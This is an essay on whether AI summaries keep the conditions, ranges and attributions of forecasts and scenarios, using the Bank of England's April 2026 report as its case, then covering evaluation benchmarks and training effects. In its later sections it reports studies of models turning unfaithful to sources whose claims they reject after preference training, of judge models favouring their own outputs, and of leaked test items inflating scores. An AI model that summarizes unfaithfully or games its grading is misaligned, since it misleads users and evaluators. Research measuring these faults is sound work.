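The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) wrote its 2019 guidance partly for the people who pass findings on to the public. The guidance gives separate advice for different expressions of uncertainty, such as a verbal description, an approximate probability and a full probability distribution. Under EFSA's companion guidance from 2018, scientists who can't quantify a source of uncertainty must report their result as conditional on an assumption about it, so the result has the same structure as a scenario. The British government's uncertainty toolkit for its analysts covers scenarios directly, as a way to explore uncertainty that is hard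 to quantify.

The EBU and BBC toolkit is the only one of these written for AI assistants and news. Under it, an assistant should convey "the level of certainty that is warranted" and make clear where it is adding its own views or judgement. The toolkit has no category for scenarios. "Warranted" is ambiguous for a summary, since the evidence may justify more or less certainty than the source expressed. An assistant that thinks a source is overconfident should report the source's claim and give its own doubts separately.

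OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave, and both deal mainly with the model's own confidence. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks a confident right answer above a hedged right answer. That ranking makes sense for a question like the capital of France, but if the source itself hedges, an answer that drops the hedge is inaccurate. Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should not convey more or less confidence than it has, or create false impressions through selective emphasis. The rule on emphasis would cover quoting a scenario's number without its assumptions. Neither document, in those versions, has a specific rule for scenarios.

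### Six steps

The gaps in this guidance, and the errors that people and models make, suggest a procedure:

1. Work out whether the statement is a measurement, a forecast, a scenario or someone's opinion. Words like "projection" don't settle this, so check whether the author expects the assumptions to hold.
2. Put the condition in the same sentence as the number, because people often copy single sentences.
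3. Keep the range, and say what it covers. In one of the EBU's examples, ChatGPT gave a count of seven bird flu cases as the total for "the UK and Europe" when it was for the UK alone.
4. Say whether the source gave a probability. If it didn't, say so, or readers may assume that the middle scenario is the likeliest.
5. Name who made the claim, and when. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a finding about forest fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London.
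6. Mark anything the assistant adds, including newer facts, its own judgement and simple calculations such as a midpoint.

The second step needs a limit, because a long report can have dozens of assumptions. An assistant should keep the ones that differ between scenarios, since they explain why the numbers differ. It should also keep a shared assumption if changing it would noticeably change the answer, and it can usually leave out the rest.

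### The Bank of England's April 2026 report

The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) is a good test of a summary because it mixes several kinds of claim. War in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, and the Bank replaced its usual three-year central forecast with three scenarios, none "being designated as a central projection". The report still contained a staff forecast for the next six months.

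| Claim in the report | Kind | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation was 3.3% in March | Measurement | Nothing further |
| Inflation will be 3.3% in the third quarter | Staff forecast | Energy prices following the futures markets |
| Food price inflation will be 4.6% by September | Staff forecast | The same |
| Food price inflation could be 6% to 7% by the end of the year | What businesses told the Bank's regional agents | Those businesses' own judgement |
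| Inflation will peak at 3.6%, 3.7% or 6.2% | Scenarios | The assumptions of each scenario |
| The Bank's interest rate will rise to about 5.25% by early 2027 | Staff simulation | Scenario C, with the Bank knowing that it is happening |

The first two rows have the same number, so an assistant could easily give the March measurement as the forecast or the reverse. The two food figures are also close together in the report, so an assistant could mix them up and wrongly write "the Bank forecasts food inflation of 7%".

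The scenarios differ mainly in energy prices and in second-round effects, which occur when workers and firms respond to higher inflation by raising pay and prices further.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price at its peak | $108 a barrel | $108 | $130 |
| Oil price in mid-2029 | $72 | $81 | $92 |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
| Peak inflation | 3.6%, end of 2026 | 3.7%, end of 2026 | 6.2%, early 2027 |
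| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Scenario A also assumes that households cut their spending by more than they usually do when their incomes fall.

All three scenarios assume that the Bank's interest rate follows the path implied by financial markets, which peaks at 4.2% in 2027. In the simulation in the last row of the first table, staff let the rate rise to about 5.25%, and inflation peaked below 6.2%. The 5.25% interest rate and 6.2% inflation therefore come from different model runs.

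A model that reads only the report's summary table would also get the peaks wrong. The table shows the second quarter of each year, and its highest inflation figure for Scenario C is 5.6%, while the text gives the peak as 6.2%.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026) includes minutes in which most of the nine members of the committee that sets interest rates described their views of the scenarios. Andrew Bailey, the governor, put most weight on Scenario B and "some weight" on C. Dave Ramsden weighted A and B equally. Sarah Breeden did not think C was likely, and Swati Dhingra thought all three remained possible. Catherine Mann expected stronger second-round effects than the scenarios allowed for. Neither the committee nor these members gave numerical probabilities, so a summary can report which way a member leaned but can't attach a number to it.

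### How the press reported it

Most of the coverage kept some version of the condition on the 6.2%, even where it called the scenarios forecasts. Milliken (2026), in a Reuters summary, wrote that the Bank had "produced forecasts for three separate scenarios", but also set out the assumptions of each, so a reader could still tell that the figures were conditional. The summary also reversed an assumption, which a reader could not have corrected. It said that households "prioritise spending" in Scenario A, where the Bank had written "saving".

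Kelso (2026), in *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead*, correctly told readers that the worst-case numbers "are not a forecast", but paired inflation of 6.2% with interest rates of 5.25%, which come from two separate model runs. The article also described oil as "remaining above $130 a barrel", although that is the scenario's peak.

Wording can vary within one outlet on one day. On the BBC's live page, *Bank of England holds UK interest rate at 3.75%*, Jordan, Musafer, Peachey and colleagues (2026) wrote in one entry that the Bank gave no probabilities and that the governor leaned towards Scenario B, but in another they mentioned "a forecast 6%". In the opening summary, they reported that the Bank had pointed to possible "forceful" rate rises, but they left out that the committee had connected a forceful response to an outcome like Scenario C in its minutes. They also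 described six rate rises as leading to 5.5%, but six quarter-point rises from 3.75% lead to 5.25%.

Some errors came from reading several scenarios together. The Guardian's *Bank of England leaves interest rates on hold* reported that unemployment "will go up to at least 5.5%" in all three cases. The figure is right, but the three cases don't cover every possibility, so even a result they share depends on their assumptions. By November the Bank reported stronger activity than it had expected and signs that the labour market was stabilizing. Newswav's *Why did the Bank keep interest rates the same despite rising inflation?* called Scenario C the "most extreme forecast" and gave its peak unemployment as 5.6%. That is the highest figure in the Bank's summary table, but the text gives a peak of 5.7%.

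Members' views were also easy to overstate. Khaleej Times' *Bank of England holds rates, warns of inflation threat from Iran war* reported that around half of the other members who voted to hold rates put most weight on Scenario B. The minutes clearly support this for only two of these seven members, Breeden and Clare Lombardelli.

Rathbones' *Inflation could rise to 6.2%, forcing six base rate hikes* (2026) leaves the condition out of its headline. The word "could" makes the claim hard to call false, but readers still don't know what to watch for.

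A vague condition can make a forecast look wrong later. Sledge (2026), in *Bank of England holds interest rates as inflation risks skyrocketing*, wrote that inflation could hit 6.2% "if the Middle East energy shock worsens". The shock did worsen. By the Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), energy prices had risen further, and the Bank expected inflation to reach about 5% by mid-2027. But the conditions for 6.2% had not occurred, because oil had averaged $108 a barrel in the weeks before the report, not $130, and there was still little evidence of second-round effects. Someone who remembered Sledge's sentence might therefore conclude, mistakenly, that the Bank had been wrong in April.

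### Bad, passable and good summaries

Suppose a user asked an assistant on 30 April what the Bank expected for inflation. It could answer in one sentence:

| Quality | Summary |
|---|---|
| Bad | The Bank of England forecasts that inflation will reach 6.2% next year. |
| Passable | The Bank of England says inflation could reach 6.2% early next year if energy prices rise sharply and stay high. |
| Good | Bank of England staff forecast 3.3% inflation for the third quarter of 2026; the Bank's longer-term scenarios, which have no stated probabilities, peak at 3.6% or 3.7% if energy prices ease, and at 6.2% if they surge, stay high and feed strongly into wages and prices. |

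The passable sentence is accurate, but it gives the most extreme scenario when the user asked what the Bank expected. It would be a reasonable reply to "How bad could it get?", though it should then include that the Bank gave no probability. The good sentence is dense, and most users would probably prefer it split in two.

A paragraph has room for more mistakes as well as more detail. Here is a bad one:

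> The Bank of England expects inflation to peak at 3.7% at the end of this year, although it could be anywhere between 3.6% and 6.2%. Interest rates will rise to 5.25% to bring it back down.

The summary presents the middle scenario as a central forecast and an illustrative simulation as a plan, and its scenario range reads like a prediction interval. A check that only matched numbers against the source would miss these errors, because every number in the summary is in the Bank's report.

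A passable paragraph avoids those errors but leaves out much of what the user needs:

> The Bank of England has set out three scenarios for inflation. It peaks at 3.6% in Scenario A, 3.7% in Scenario B and 6.2% in Scenario C, which assumes much higher energy prices. The Bank warned that the outlook is highly uncertain.

The staff forecast is missing, and so is the difference between A and B. "Highly uncertain" is the Bank's own view, but it doesn't tell readers whether anyone judged 6.2% to be likely. A good paragraph would be:

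> Bank of England staff expect inflation of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, assuming energy prices follow the futures markets. Beyond that, the Bank's April report gives three scenarios instead of a central forecast. If oil peaks at $108 a barrel and then falls, inflation peaks at 3.6% at the end of 2026, or 3.7% if the fall is slower and wages and prices respond a little. Inflation peaks at 6.2% in early 2027 if oil reaches $130, energy stays expensive, and wages and prices respond strongly. All three scenarios assume that interest rates follow the path markets implied in April. The Bank gave no probabilities, but its governor put most weight on the 3.7% scenario.

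The assistant could usefully add that oil touched $126 a barrel on the day of publication, as Khaleej Times reported, and that the scenarios used market prices from before that spike. The $126 price comes from outside the report, so it belongs in its own sentence with its own source. It also needs some care, because one day's price is not directly comparable with the Bank's chart, which shows past prices as quarterly averages.

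By December 2026, this paragraph would be a poor answer to the same question, even if it summarized the April report faithfully. An assistant should then start with the November projection of about 5% and mention the April scenarios only if the user asks about them.

### One number, long answers and hidden forecasts

People who have to set a budget or choose a mortgage often want one number. Writing for the broker Pepperstone, Brown (2026) complained in *April 2026 BoE Review* that the scenarios were "too disparate to provide any signal at all". That is an overstatement, because A and B had nearly the same peak and C was the outlier, so readers could see that a further surge in energy prices was the main danger. But it is reasonable to want a baseline, and the Bank went back to publishing one in July.

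An assistant can't supply the missing number by averaging the three peaks. The mean is 4.5%, which is 0.9 points above the peak in Scenario A, 0.8 above B and 1.7 below C. It also gives each scenario a weight of one third, which nobody at the Bank had proposed. Nor would the average help a household that could afford its mortgage under A and B but not under C. The assistant can offer the 3.3% for the third quarter, which is an actual forecast. For the peak, it can give the scenario whose condition matches the user's own view of energy prices.

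Keeping the condition also takes less space than people may expect. The bad sentence above has 12 words, and "Inflation would peak at 6.2% in the Bank of England's worst scenario, in which energy prices surge and stay high" has 20. If there is no room for those eight words, the assistant should leave out the 6.2%. It could instead write "The Bank's scenarios for inflation depend mainly on how far energy prices rise", which would not mislead readers.

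The worry about hedging is the most serious of these complaints, because an assistant that becomes too cautious about numbers may describe everything as a scenario. Someone who read only that the Bank's figures "are not a forecast" could miss that staff had made one. Taylor rightly pointed out that the April report had no central forecast of the usual kind, but that applies only to the three-year outlook. The six-month forecast could be checked, and the July edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) showed that June inflation was 2.6%, 0.4 points lower than forecast in April. If an assistant had softened the forecast to "inflation may stay around 3%", readers couldn't have held the Bank to it.

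A summary should distinguish expectations from scenarios, even if every forecast is a "what-if", as Taylor argues. The 3.3% forecast and Scenario A both assume that energy prices follow the futures markets, but staff presented the first as what they expected. The wording "expects 3.3%, assuming energy prices follow the futures markets" keeps both the expectation and the condition. The Bank called the projection of about 5% in November a "reasonable baseline", so an assistant that listed it as one of three scenarios would understate the weight the Bank gave it.

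### Should an assistant add its own probability?

When a source gives no probability, an assistant could estimate one. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) that AI forecasters nearly match professionals, which strengthens the case for doing so.

Schneider argued that users will fill in their own probabilities if experts give none. That argument applies here too, and it is stronger when the estimate comes from a forecaster with a good record.

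But a good forecasting record doesn't transfer easily to a figure an assistant adds to a summary. Forecasters can build such a record only on questions with clear answers that arrive soon enough to score. The peak in Scenario C was less than a year away, so a similar method might have worked reasonably well for it, but nobody has a comparable record for emissions in 2100.

A scenario is also hard to forecast because it isn't a single event. Inflation will almost certainly never follow the exact path of Scenario C, and the Bank did not say how close would count. The assistant should estimate the chance of something that anyone can check later, such as inflation above 5% in any month before July 2027. Suppose it thinks there is a 15% chance that energy prices rise as they do in Scenario C, a 60% chance of inflation above 5% if they do, and a 5% chance if they don't. The overall chance is

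0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 13%

These inputs are invented for illustration, but showing them lets users substitute their own. Someone who thought the energy shock was twice as likely would get about 22%.

Before estimating anything, the assistant should look for evidence of likelihood in the source. The Bank gave no probability for Scenario C, but it reported that the scenario's first-year energy prices were in the upper tail of the distribution implied by options, which are contracts whose prices reflect how traders value the chance of large moves. A user can learn a good deal from this and the members' stated views about how the Bank and the markets saw the scenario.

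The greatest risk is that readers attribute the assistant's number to the source. If an assistant wrote "the Bank's worst case, which has a 13% chance, is 6.2%", anyone quoting it would probably credit the 13% to the Bank. The 13% was the probability of inflation above 5%, not of the scenario.

On balance, an assistant asked only to summarize a document should not add a probability. It should say that the source gave none and, if the user seems to need one for a decision, offer to estimate it. When a user asks what will actually happen, refusing to estimate would be unhelpful, and the assistant should answer in a separate sentence:

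> The Bank gave no probability for this scenario. As of 30 April 2026, I estimate a 13% chance that inflation will exceed 5% in some month before July 2027, based on a 15% chance of a further energy shock.

The date matters because such estimates go stale quickly. Six months later, inflation of about 5% was the Bank's central projection.

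## How to measure whether a summary keeps the source's uncertainty

Developers usually score summaries automatically, because checking thousands by hand is slow and expensive. The most common scores measure how similar a summary is to its source. They are a poor test of whether the summary keeps the source's uncertainty, because a sentence that drops "possible" or "in Scenario C" still matches the rest of the original and can score well.

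### Why similarity scores miss the error

Du and colleagues calculated one such score, BERTScore, for their clinical rewrites. BERTScore uses a language model to turn words into lists of numbers, then measures how closely the words in two texts match. All 12 combinations of model, task and prompt scored between 82% and 86.5%, although the share of retained claims that kept their level of uncertainty ranged from 34% to 63%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's plain clinician summaries and gpt-oss-120b's guarded ones had almost identical BERTScores (84.65% and 84.64%), but 46% of claims kept their level of uncertainty in the first set and 56% in the second.

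The guarded prompts raised every BERTScore by about 2 points, but a developer who saw a score rise from 82% to 84% couldn't tell whether the model had restored its hedges or just copied more of the source.

Similarity scores can be higher for a sentence that changes the source's certainty than for one that keeps it. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), the independent researcher Alex Kwon compared several sentences with "Alice's clearance is admin", using a scale on which 1 is a perfect match. A version with "might" scored 0.92, while a confident paraphrase scored 0.90. Even the denial, "not an admin", scored 0.78.

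Checks that only match a summary's numbers against its source have a similar weakness, as the bad summary of the Bank of England's April report showed.

### Rule-based checks

Kwon's *FACTWASH* (2026) presents a free program that compares a note an AI system is about to store with the text it came from. It uses word lists to detect whether the note has lost a denial, a condition, a hedge or the name of whoever made the claim. Kwon tested the lists on 105,596 sentences that other researchers had labelled. In the table, precision is the share of detections that were right, recall is the share of real cases the list found, and F1 combines the two.

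| What the list looks for | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

A list of ways to say "not" in English can be nearly complete because there are few of them, but there are countless ways to express doubt or credit a source. Kwon added 40 terms to catch a set of unusual phrasings, which raised recall on that set from 25% to 92%. Recall was 14% on a similar set written afterwards.

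The weak result for conditions matters most for scenarios. Some of the errors were false alarms, since "if" can mean "whether" and "assuming" can be part of "assuming command". Scenario reports add a different problem, because "under SSP5-8.5" states a condition without a conditional word. A checker could partly solve this by starting with a list of the scenario names in each report.

Kwon also used a small model to check one sentence at a time for a hedge or an attribution. The model had to quote the words that showed it, and the program discarded any answer whose quotation wasn't in the sentence. On 200 sentences for each task, recall rose from 62% to 79% for hedges and from 45% to 60% for attribution, with little change in precision.

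That 17-point gain is in finding hedges in single sentences. The released program doesn't necessarily catch 17 points more bad rewrites, because its model can cancel warnings but not raise them. When Kwon let the model raise warnings on real notes, the program caught no additional errors and its precision fell by 7 points.

Invented claims are sometimes a bigger problem than lost hedges. Among 20 bad notes made from conversations full of hearsay, 11 had lost a hedge, attribution, denial or similar limit. Among 29 bad notes made from business emails, only 2 had, and the rest contained invented or wrongly inferred claims. Nobody knows how common each kind of error is in summaries of forecasts, so a test should count invented claims separately.

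### Model judges with question lists

A simpler method is to show a model the source and the rewrite and ask whether the rewrite is misleading. Kwon tried this on 44 real notes, 20 of which a human labeller had marked as misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20, often explaining that the note preserved the "core fact". The larger Claude Sonnet 5 missed half. FACTWASH's rules caught 95%, with more false alarms, but that comparison probably overstates their advantage, since Kwon appears to have tuned them on notes from the same collection. When the notes used deliberately unusual phrasing, Haiku caught 92% of the misleading ones and the rules caught 58%.

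More specific questions should make it harder for a judge to check only the core fact. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model write 30 questions for checking summaries, including six about certainty. The table gives shortened versions.

| Does the summary… | What the question can catch |
|---|---|
| present an uncertain or conditional claim as definite? | Overstatement |
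| add confidence or precision, as with "proves" or "exactly"? | Overstatement |
| reflect the source's probabilities accurately? | Errors in either direction |
| leave out hedges such as "may"? | Overstatement |
| credit claims to the same people or studies? | Wrong attribution |
| turn a hypothesis into an established fact? | Overstatement |

None of the six questions is specifically about added doubt. The one about probabilities could detect it, but only where the source gives a likelihood. Another question on the list covers missing conditions, which a test of scenarios would need to cover. Anyone who averages the six scores should first reverse the ones for probabilities and attribution, because "yes" is a good answer to those two questions and a bad answer to the other four.

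In the study, a judge scored each question from 1 to 10, and a small program trained on English examples turned the scores into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. For news summaries in eight other languages, the verdicts averaged 74.9% accuracy, compared with 70.1% when the same judge gave a verdict directly. Both figures give faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight. This supports using a list of questions, but it doesn't validate the ones about certainty, because the human labels covered faithfulness in general. In a related test on answers to questions, scoring each group of questions separately instead of all at once raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.0%.

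A judge can also compare the certainty of two texts directly. Belem and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders and counted a tie if swapping the order reversed the judge's preference. They checked the judge against 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. Its correlation with the group's average answer was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for one annotator, but not for a careful panel.

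Some model judges may also give a summary a lower score for keeping the source's hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model judges, unlike human judges, were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. The models it tested are now old, but a developer can easily test a new judge by giving it pairs of equally faithful summaries, one of a hedged source and one of a confident source, and comparing the scores.

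### Reader tests

Rules and model judges grade the text, but a summary can contain all the right words and still mislead readers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines a text as calibrated if it enables its readers to make calibrated forecasts.

That definition needs a change before it can be used for summaries. If the source is overconfident, a faithful summary will make its readers overconfident too. The fair comparison is between people who read the summary and people who read the source. For the Bank of England's April report, researchers could randomly assign participants to one or the other, then ask both groups:

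- What would have to happen for the 6.2% figure to apply?
- Did the Bank say how likely that was? If so, what probability did it give?
- How likely do you think it is that inflation will exceed 5%?

The first two questions have correct answers. Answers to the third show whether the summary changed people's expectations. If the report's readers said 20% on average and the summary's readers said 45%, the summary made high inflation seem much more likely than the report did.

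A summary may also do better than its source, for example by adding "at least 90%" after the IPCC's "very likely".

A summary's effect on readers needs its own test, because the best-calibrated numbers don't always have the best effect on people. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 people judged whether images showed cancerous white blood cells, practised with predictions from a highly accurate AI system, and then judged new images alone. People who had seen the system's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy, became better calibrated, while those who had seen corrected probabilities did not. The experiment studied how people learn a skill, not how they read summaries.

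Reader tests are too slow to run on every version of a model. They are more useful for checking whether faster grading methods predict what people understand from a sample of summaries.

### A test for forecasts and scenarios

No published benchmark appears to test whether summaries preserve the difference between a forecast and a scenario. *What If TSF* (2026) tests whether models can make forecasts under given scenarios, and *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* (2026) tests what models infer from "if" sentences, but neither involves summarizing a report.

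The test closest to measuring whether a summary keeps its source's uncertainty is part of *MemFail*, a benchmark for AI memory (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026). It used short essays about invented people, each containing a rule such as "Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation". After a memory system had stored the essay, a model had to say whether Sylas would draw a map after meditating. If the system had dropped the condition, the model would probably say yes.

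In a harder version of the test, the behaviour, the condition and the link between them were in three separate sentences. All four memory systems tended to lose important details, and giving them stronger models helped little. The essays were about personal habits, but long reports often separate a figure from its assumptions in the same way, so summaries of them may lose important details too.

A benchmark for forecasts and scenarios could borrow that design:

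1. Collect 400 passages from fields such as energy, economics and climate, with 100 point forecasts, 100 prediction intervals, 100 scenarios and 100 scenarios containing an interval.
2. Include pairs that share a topic and a number but differ in kind, so that a model can't guess the kind from the subject.
3. Put some conditions several sentences away from the figures that depend on them.
4. Request both summaries and answers to questions such as "What will happen to demand?", which invite a forecast.
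5. Grade each output on kind, condition, range, probability status and attribution.

Suppose the source is the town planner's statement that, if the planned data centre opens, there is a 90% chance that peak demand in 2035 will be between 140 and 185 megawatts.

| Grade | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Presents the range as depending on an assumption | "Demand will be between 140 and 185 megawatts" |
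| Condition | Says that the data centre has to open | "In one scenario" |
| Range | Gives 140 to 185 megawatts | "About 160 megawatts" |
| Probability status | Gives 90% as the chance if the data centre opens | "There is a 90% chance of the data centre scenario" |
| Attribution | Names the town planner | "Experts agree" |

A summary that omits the claim should count towards a separate omission rate. Otherwise an assistant could score well by leaving out every difficult passage. The benchmark should also report the five grades separately, because a single pass mark doesn't show where the errors are. If an assistant passed each grade 90% of the time and its errors were independent, only 59% of its summaries would pass all five.

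### Scoring both directions

The next table shows invented results for an imaginary assistant on the first grade. Each row is a kind of source passage, and the columns show how the assistant's summaries presented it.

| Source passage | Point forecast | Prediction interval | Scenario | Scenario with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 92 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Prediction interval | 25 | 70 | 3 | 2 |
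| Scenario | 34 | 2 | 64 | 0 |
| Scenario with interval | 12 | 28 | 22 | 38 |

The assistant correctly conveyed whether a passage was conditional or an unconditional forecast for 264 of the 400 passages (66%). It presented 76 of the 200 conditional passages (34 + 2 + 12 + 28, or 38%) as unconditional forecasts, and 12 of the 200 forecasts (6%) as conditional. It also dropped the interval from 62 of the 200 passages that had one.

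A second assistant might call everything "only a scenario". It would get a perfect score on a test that measures only overstatement, because it would never present a scenario as a forecast.

| | First assistant | "Only a scenario" assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios presented as forecasts | 38% | 0% |
| Forecasts presented as scenarios | 6% | 100% |
| Average of the two error rates | 22% | 50% |

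The second assistant's average is no better than flipping a coin for each passage.

The average gives both errors equal weight, which may not suit every use. A newspaper might worry more about false forecasts, and a company setting its budget might worry more about losing real ones. Publishing both rates lets readers choose their own weights. The mix of test passages also affects how often an assistant gets the kind right. If 90% were plain scenarios, the second assistant would be right 90% of the time.

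With 200 conditional passages, the 38% error rate has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 45%. A difference of 2 or 3 points between two assistants would therefore be weak evidence that either was better.

### Agreement between annotators

The grades can only be as reliable as the labels they are based on. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between two labelers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If the labelers agree on 90% of summaries and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.8.

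Published agreement figures are lower. Two reviewers checked whether Du and colleagues' program had correctly extracted hedges and medical claims, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.61. Kwon relabelled 40 notes without seeing their own earlier labels, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.47. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a similar scale.

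These figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people agree more easily on narrow questions. They should agree more on whether a summary says that the data centre has to open than on whether it conveys the right certainty.

Labelling the kind of claim will sometimes be hard even for experts. For example, the Bank of England's "illustrative scenario" of May 2020 was, for most purposes, a forecast. At least two people should label each passage independently, and the benchmark should separately score the passages they still disagree on after discussion.

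### Judges from the same model family

A model judge may favour its own summaries or those of related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families make 9,312 judgements between pairs of answers. No judge assessed its own answers, but each gave answers from its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did.

Measuring bias only by which answers a judge preferred made the Qwen judge seem strongly biased and the Yi judge almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, the Qwen and Yi judges both had a bias of 7.6 points. They also found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. The models were several generations old, so current judges may do better.

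Grading one summary at a time avoids the problem of order, but a model acting as judge can still favour summaries it wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested yes-or-no criteria that a computer could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. In a medical benchmark, the bias was worse for criteria that describe faults, as four of the six certainty questions do.

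Hiding the models' names does little to stop judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges favoured their own medical answers about as much without names as with them. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from several model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The safest choice is a judge unrelated to any of the models under test, with people checking a sample of its grades for each model.

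Belem and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to judge rewrites by GPT, Claude and Gemini models, so their results on hedges may be biased toward GPT. An older, unrelated classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order, which supports the comparisons among GPT models but not GPT's lead over Claude and Gemini.

### Leaked test items

A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. Kwon wrote an early version of the one-sentence check while looking at its failures, and the prompt ended up listing exact phrases from the test. That version scored 100%, but only 93% once those phrases were removed.

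Leaks are especially likely with well-known reports. A model may remember from training that 4.4°C belongs to SSP5-8.5 and include that condition, even if it would have dropped a similar one from an unfamiliar document. The benchmark should therefore use recent reports, replace them regularly and keep some passages private. It could also alter a few details. If a test passage changed the oil price in the Bank of England's Scenario C from $130 to $140, a summary that still gave $130 would show that the model was relying on memory instead of the text.

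## Training and design changes that preserve uncertainty

A benchmark can show that a model drops a forecast's conditions, but to fix the problem, developers have to change how they train the model or build the assistant around it. Published training methods mostly teach models to express their own confidence, so developers need to adapt them to teach a model to preserve a source's uncertainty.

### Why training may reward overstated certainty

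After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on example answers and then train it on feedback. In one common method, people pick the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the assistant learns to avoid hedging.

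There is good evidence that reward models give hedged statements lower scores than plain ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested one model on questions about capital cities. Plain statements received an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The researchers also checked the human choices behind the model, which included ratings of summaries. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. The difference is small, and people also slightly disliked phrases like "I'm certain", so they seem to prefer plain text to any comment on certainty.

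*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models, including some of the best available, penalize hedging too heavily. A reward model can reasonably rank a plain correct answer above a hedged one, but it should rank both above a wrong answer. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%.

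These hedges expressed the speaker's own doubt. Neither study tested whether raters mark down a summary for keeping the word "possible" from its source, so that part of the explanation is conjecture. It is plausible because a rater who hasn't read the source closely may notice only that one summary sounds vaguer.

Another possible cause is grading answers as simply right or wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way and measured the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. The gap fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on the kind of question used in training but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on other kinds. This helps explain confident wrong answers but does little to explain dropped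 conditions.

The evidence about brevity is more indirect. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized long answers, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an older preference for length. Some scored a short wrong solution to a maths problem above a correct one of about 480 words. Training a model on such scores would favor shorter answers, and hedges are easy to cut. But none of these studies trained models with different length penalties and counted the hedges, so the effect on hedging is also conjecture.

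Training can also make a model less faithful to sources whose claims it rejects. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully models summarized 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which models tended to accept in one version and reject in the other. After fine-tuning on examples, the share of faithful summaries from Tülu 3 70B, an open model, was 4.2 percentage points lower for the rejected claims. The gap grew to 31.2 points after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and less preferred answers.

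Many of the unfaithful summaries stated the opposite of the source. Models more often softened the claims in real social media posts about health, so training can add doubt as well as remove it. The gap was close to zero on subjects where models had no firm beliefs, and these subjects probably include many projections.

### Storing a claim's status in labelled fields

Developers can prevent some of the loss of stated uncertainty without training, by changing how an assistant stores its notes. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 short claims in two formats. One put the source and certainty in a bracketed aside, such as "(per an informal report; unconfirmed)". The other put the same words in fields labelled "source" and "certainty". A model then compressed each note, along with seven others, into 25 or 12 words. A reader model that didn't know the original format judged whether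 the stored claim still sounded qualified.

The qualification survived more often with labelled fields than with asides: 30.3% versus 14.4% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 56.1% versus 40.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kwon then tested parts of the change separately.

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5, percentage points | Sonnet 4.5, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields instead of an aside | +15.8 | +15.3 |
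| Adding labels to separate lines | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Full sentences instead of fragments | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Adding an irrelevant sentence | +0.8 | −10.3 |

The last row shows that extra length did not help. It may not have hurt either, because Sonnet showed a gain of 5.8 points when measured with a word-matching program but a loss when measured with the reader model.

This small, single-author study used invented claims and two models from one company. An earlier test with ten office-related claims found a difference of 3.7 points, which could have been chance, but Kwon then wrote 60 more claims, published a prediction before testing them on Haiku, and found a difference of 15.6 points. The benefit was small when the limits were looser, and under the tight limits even labelled fields lost most qualifications on Haiku.

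Kwon's record has fields for the claim, its source, its certainty and its date. A version for forecasts and scenarios could add the condition and two separate probabilities. Here is how it might store two of the town planner's statements:

| Field | Prediction interval | Scenario containing an interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Peak demand in 2035 will be 100 to 145 megawatts | Peak demand in 2035 will be 140 to 185 megawatts |
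| Condition | None stated | The planned data centre opens |
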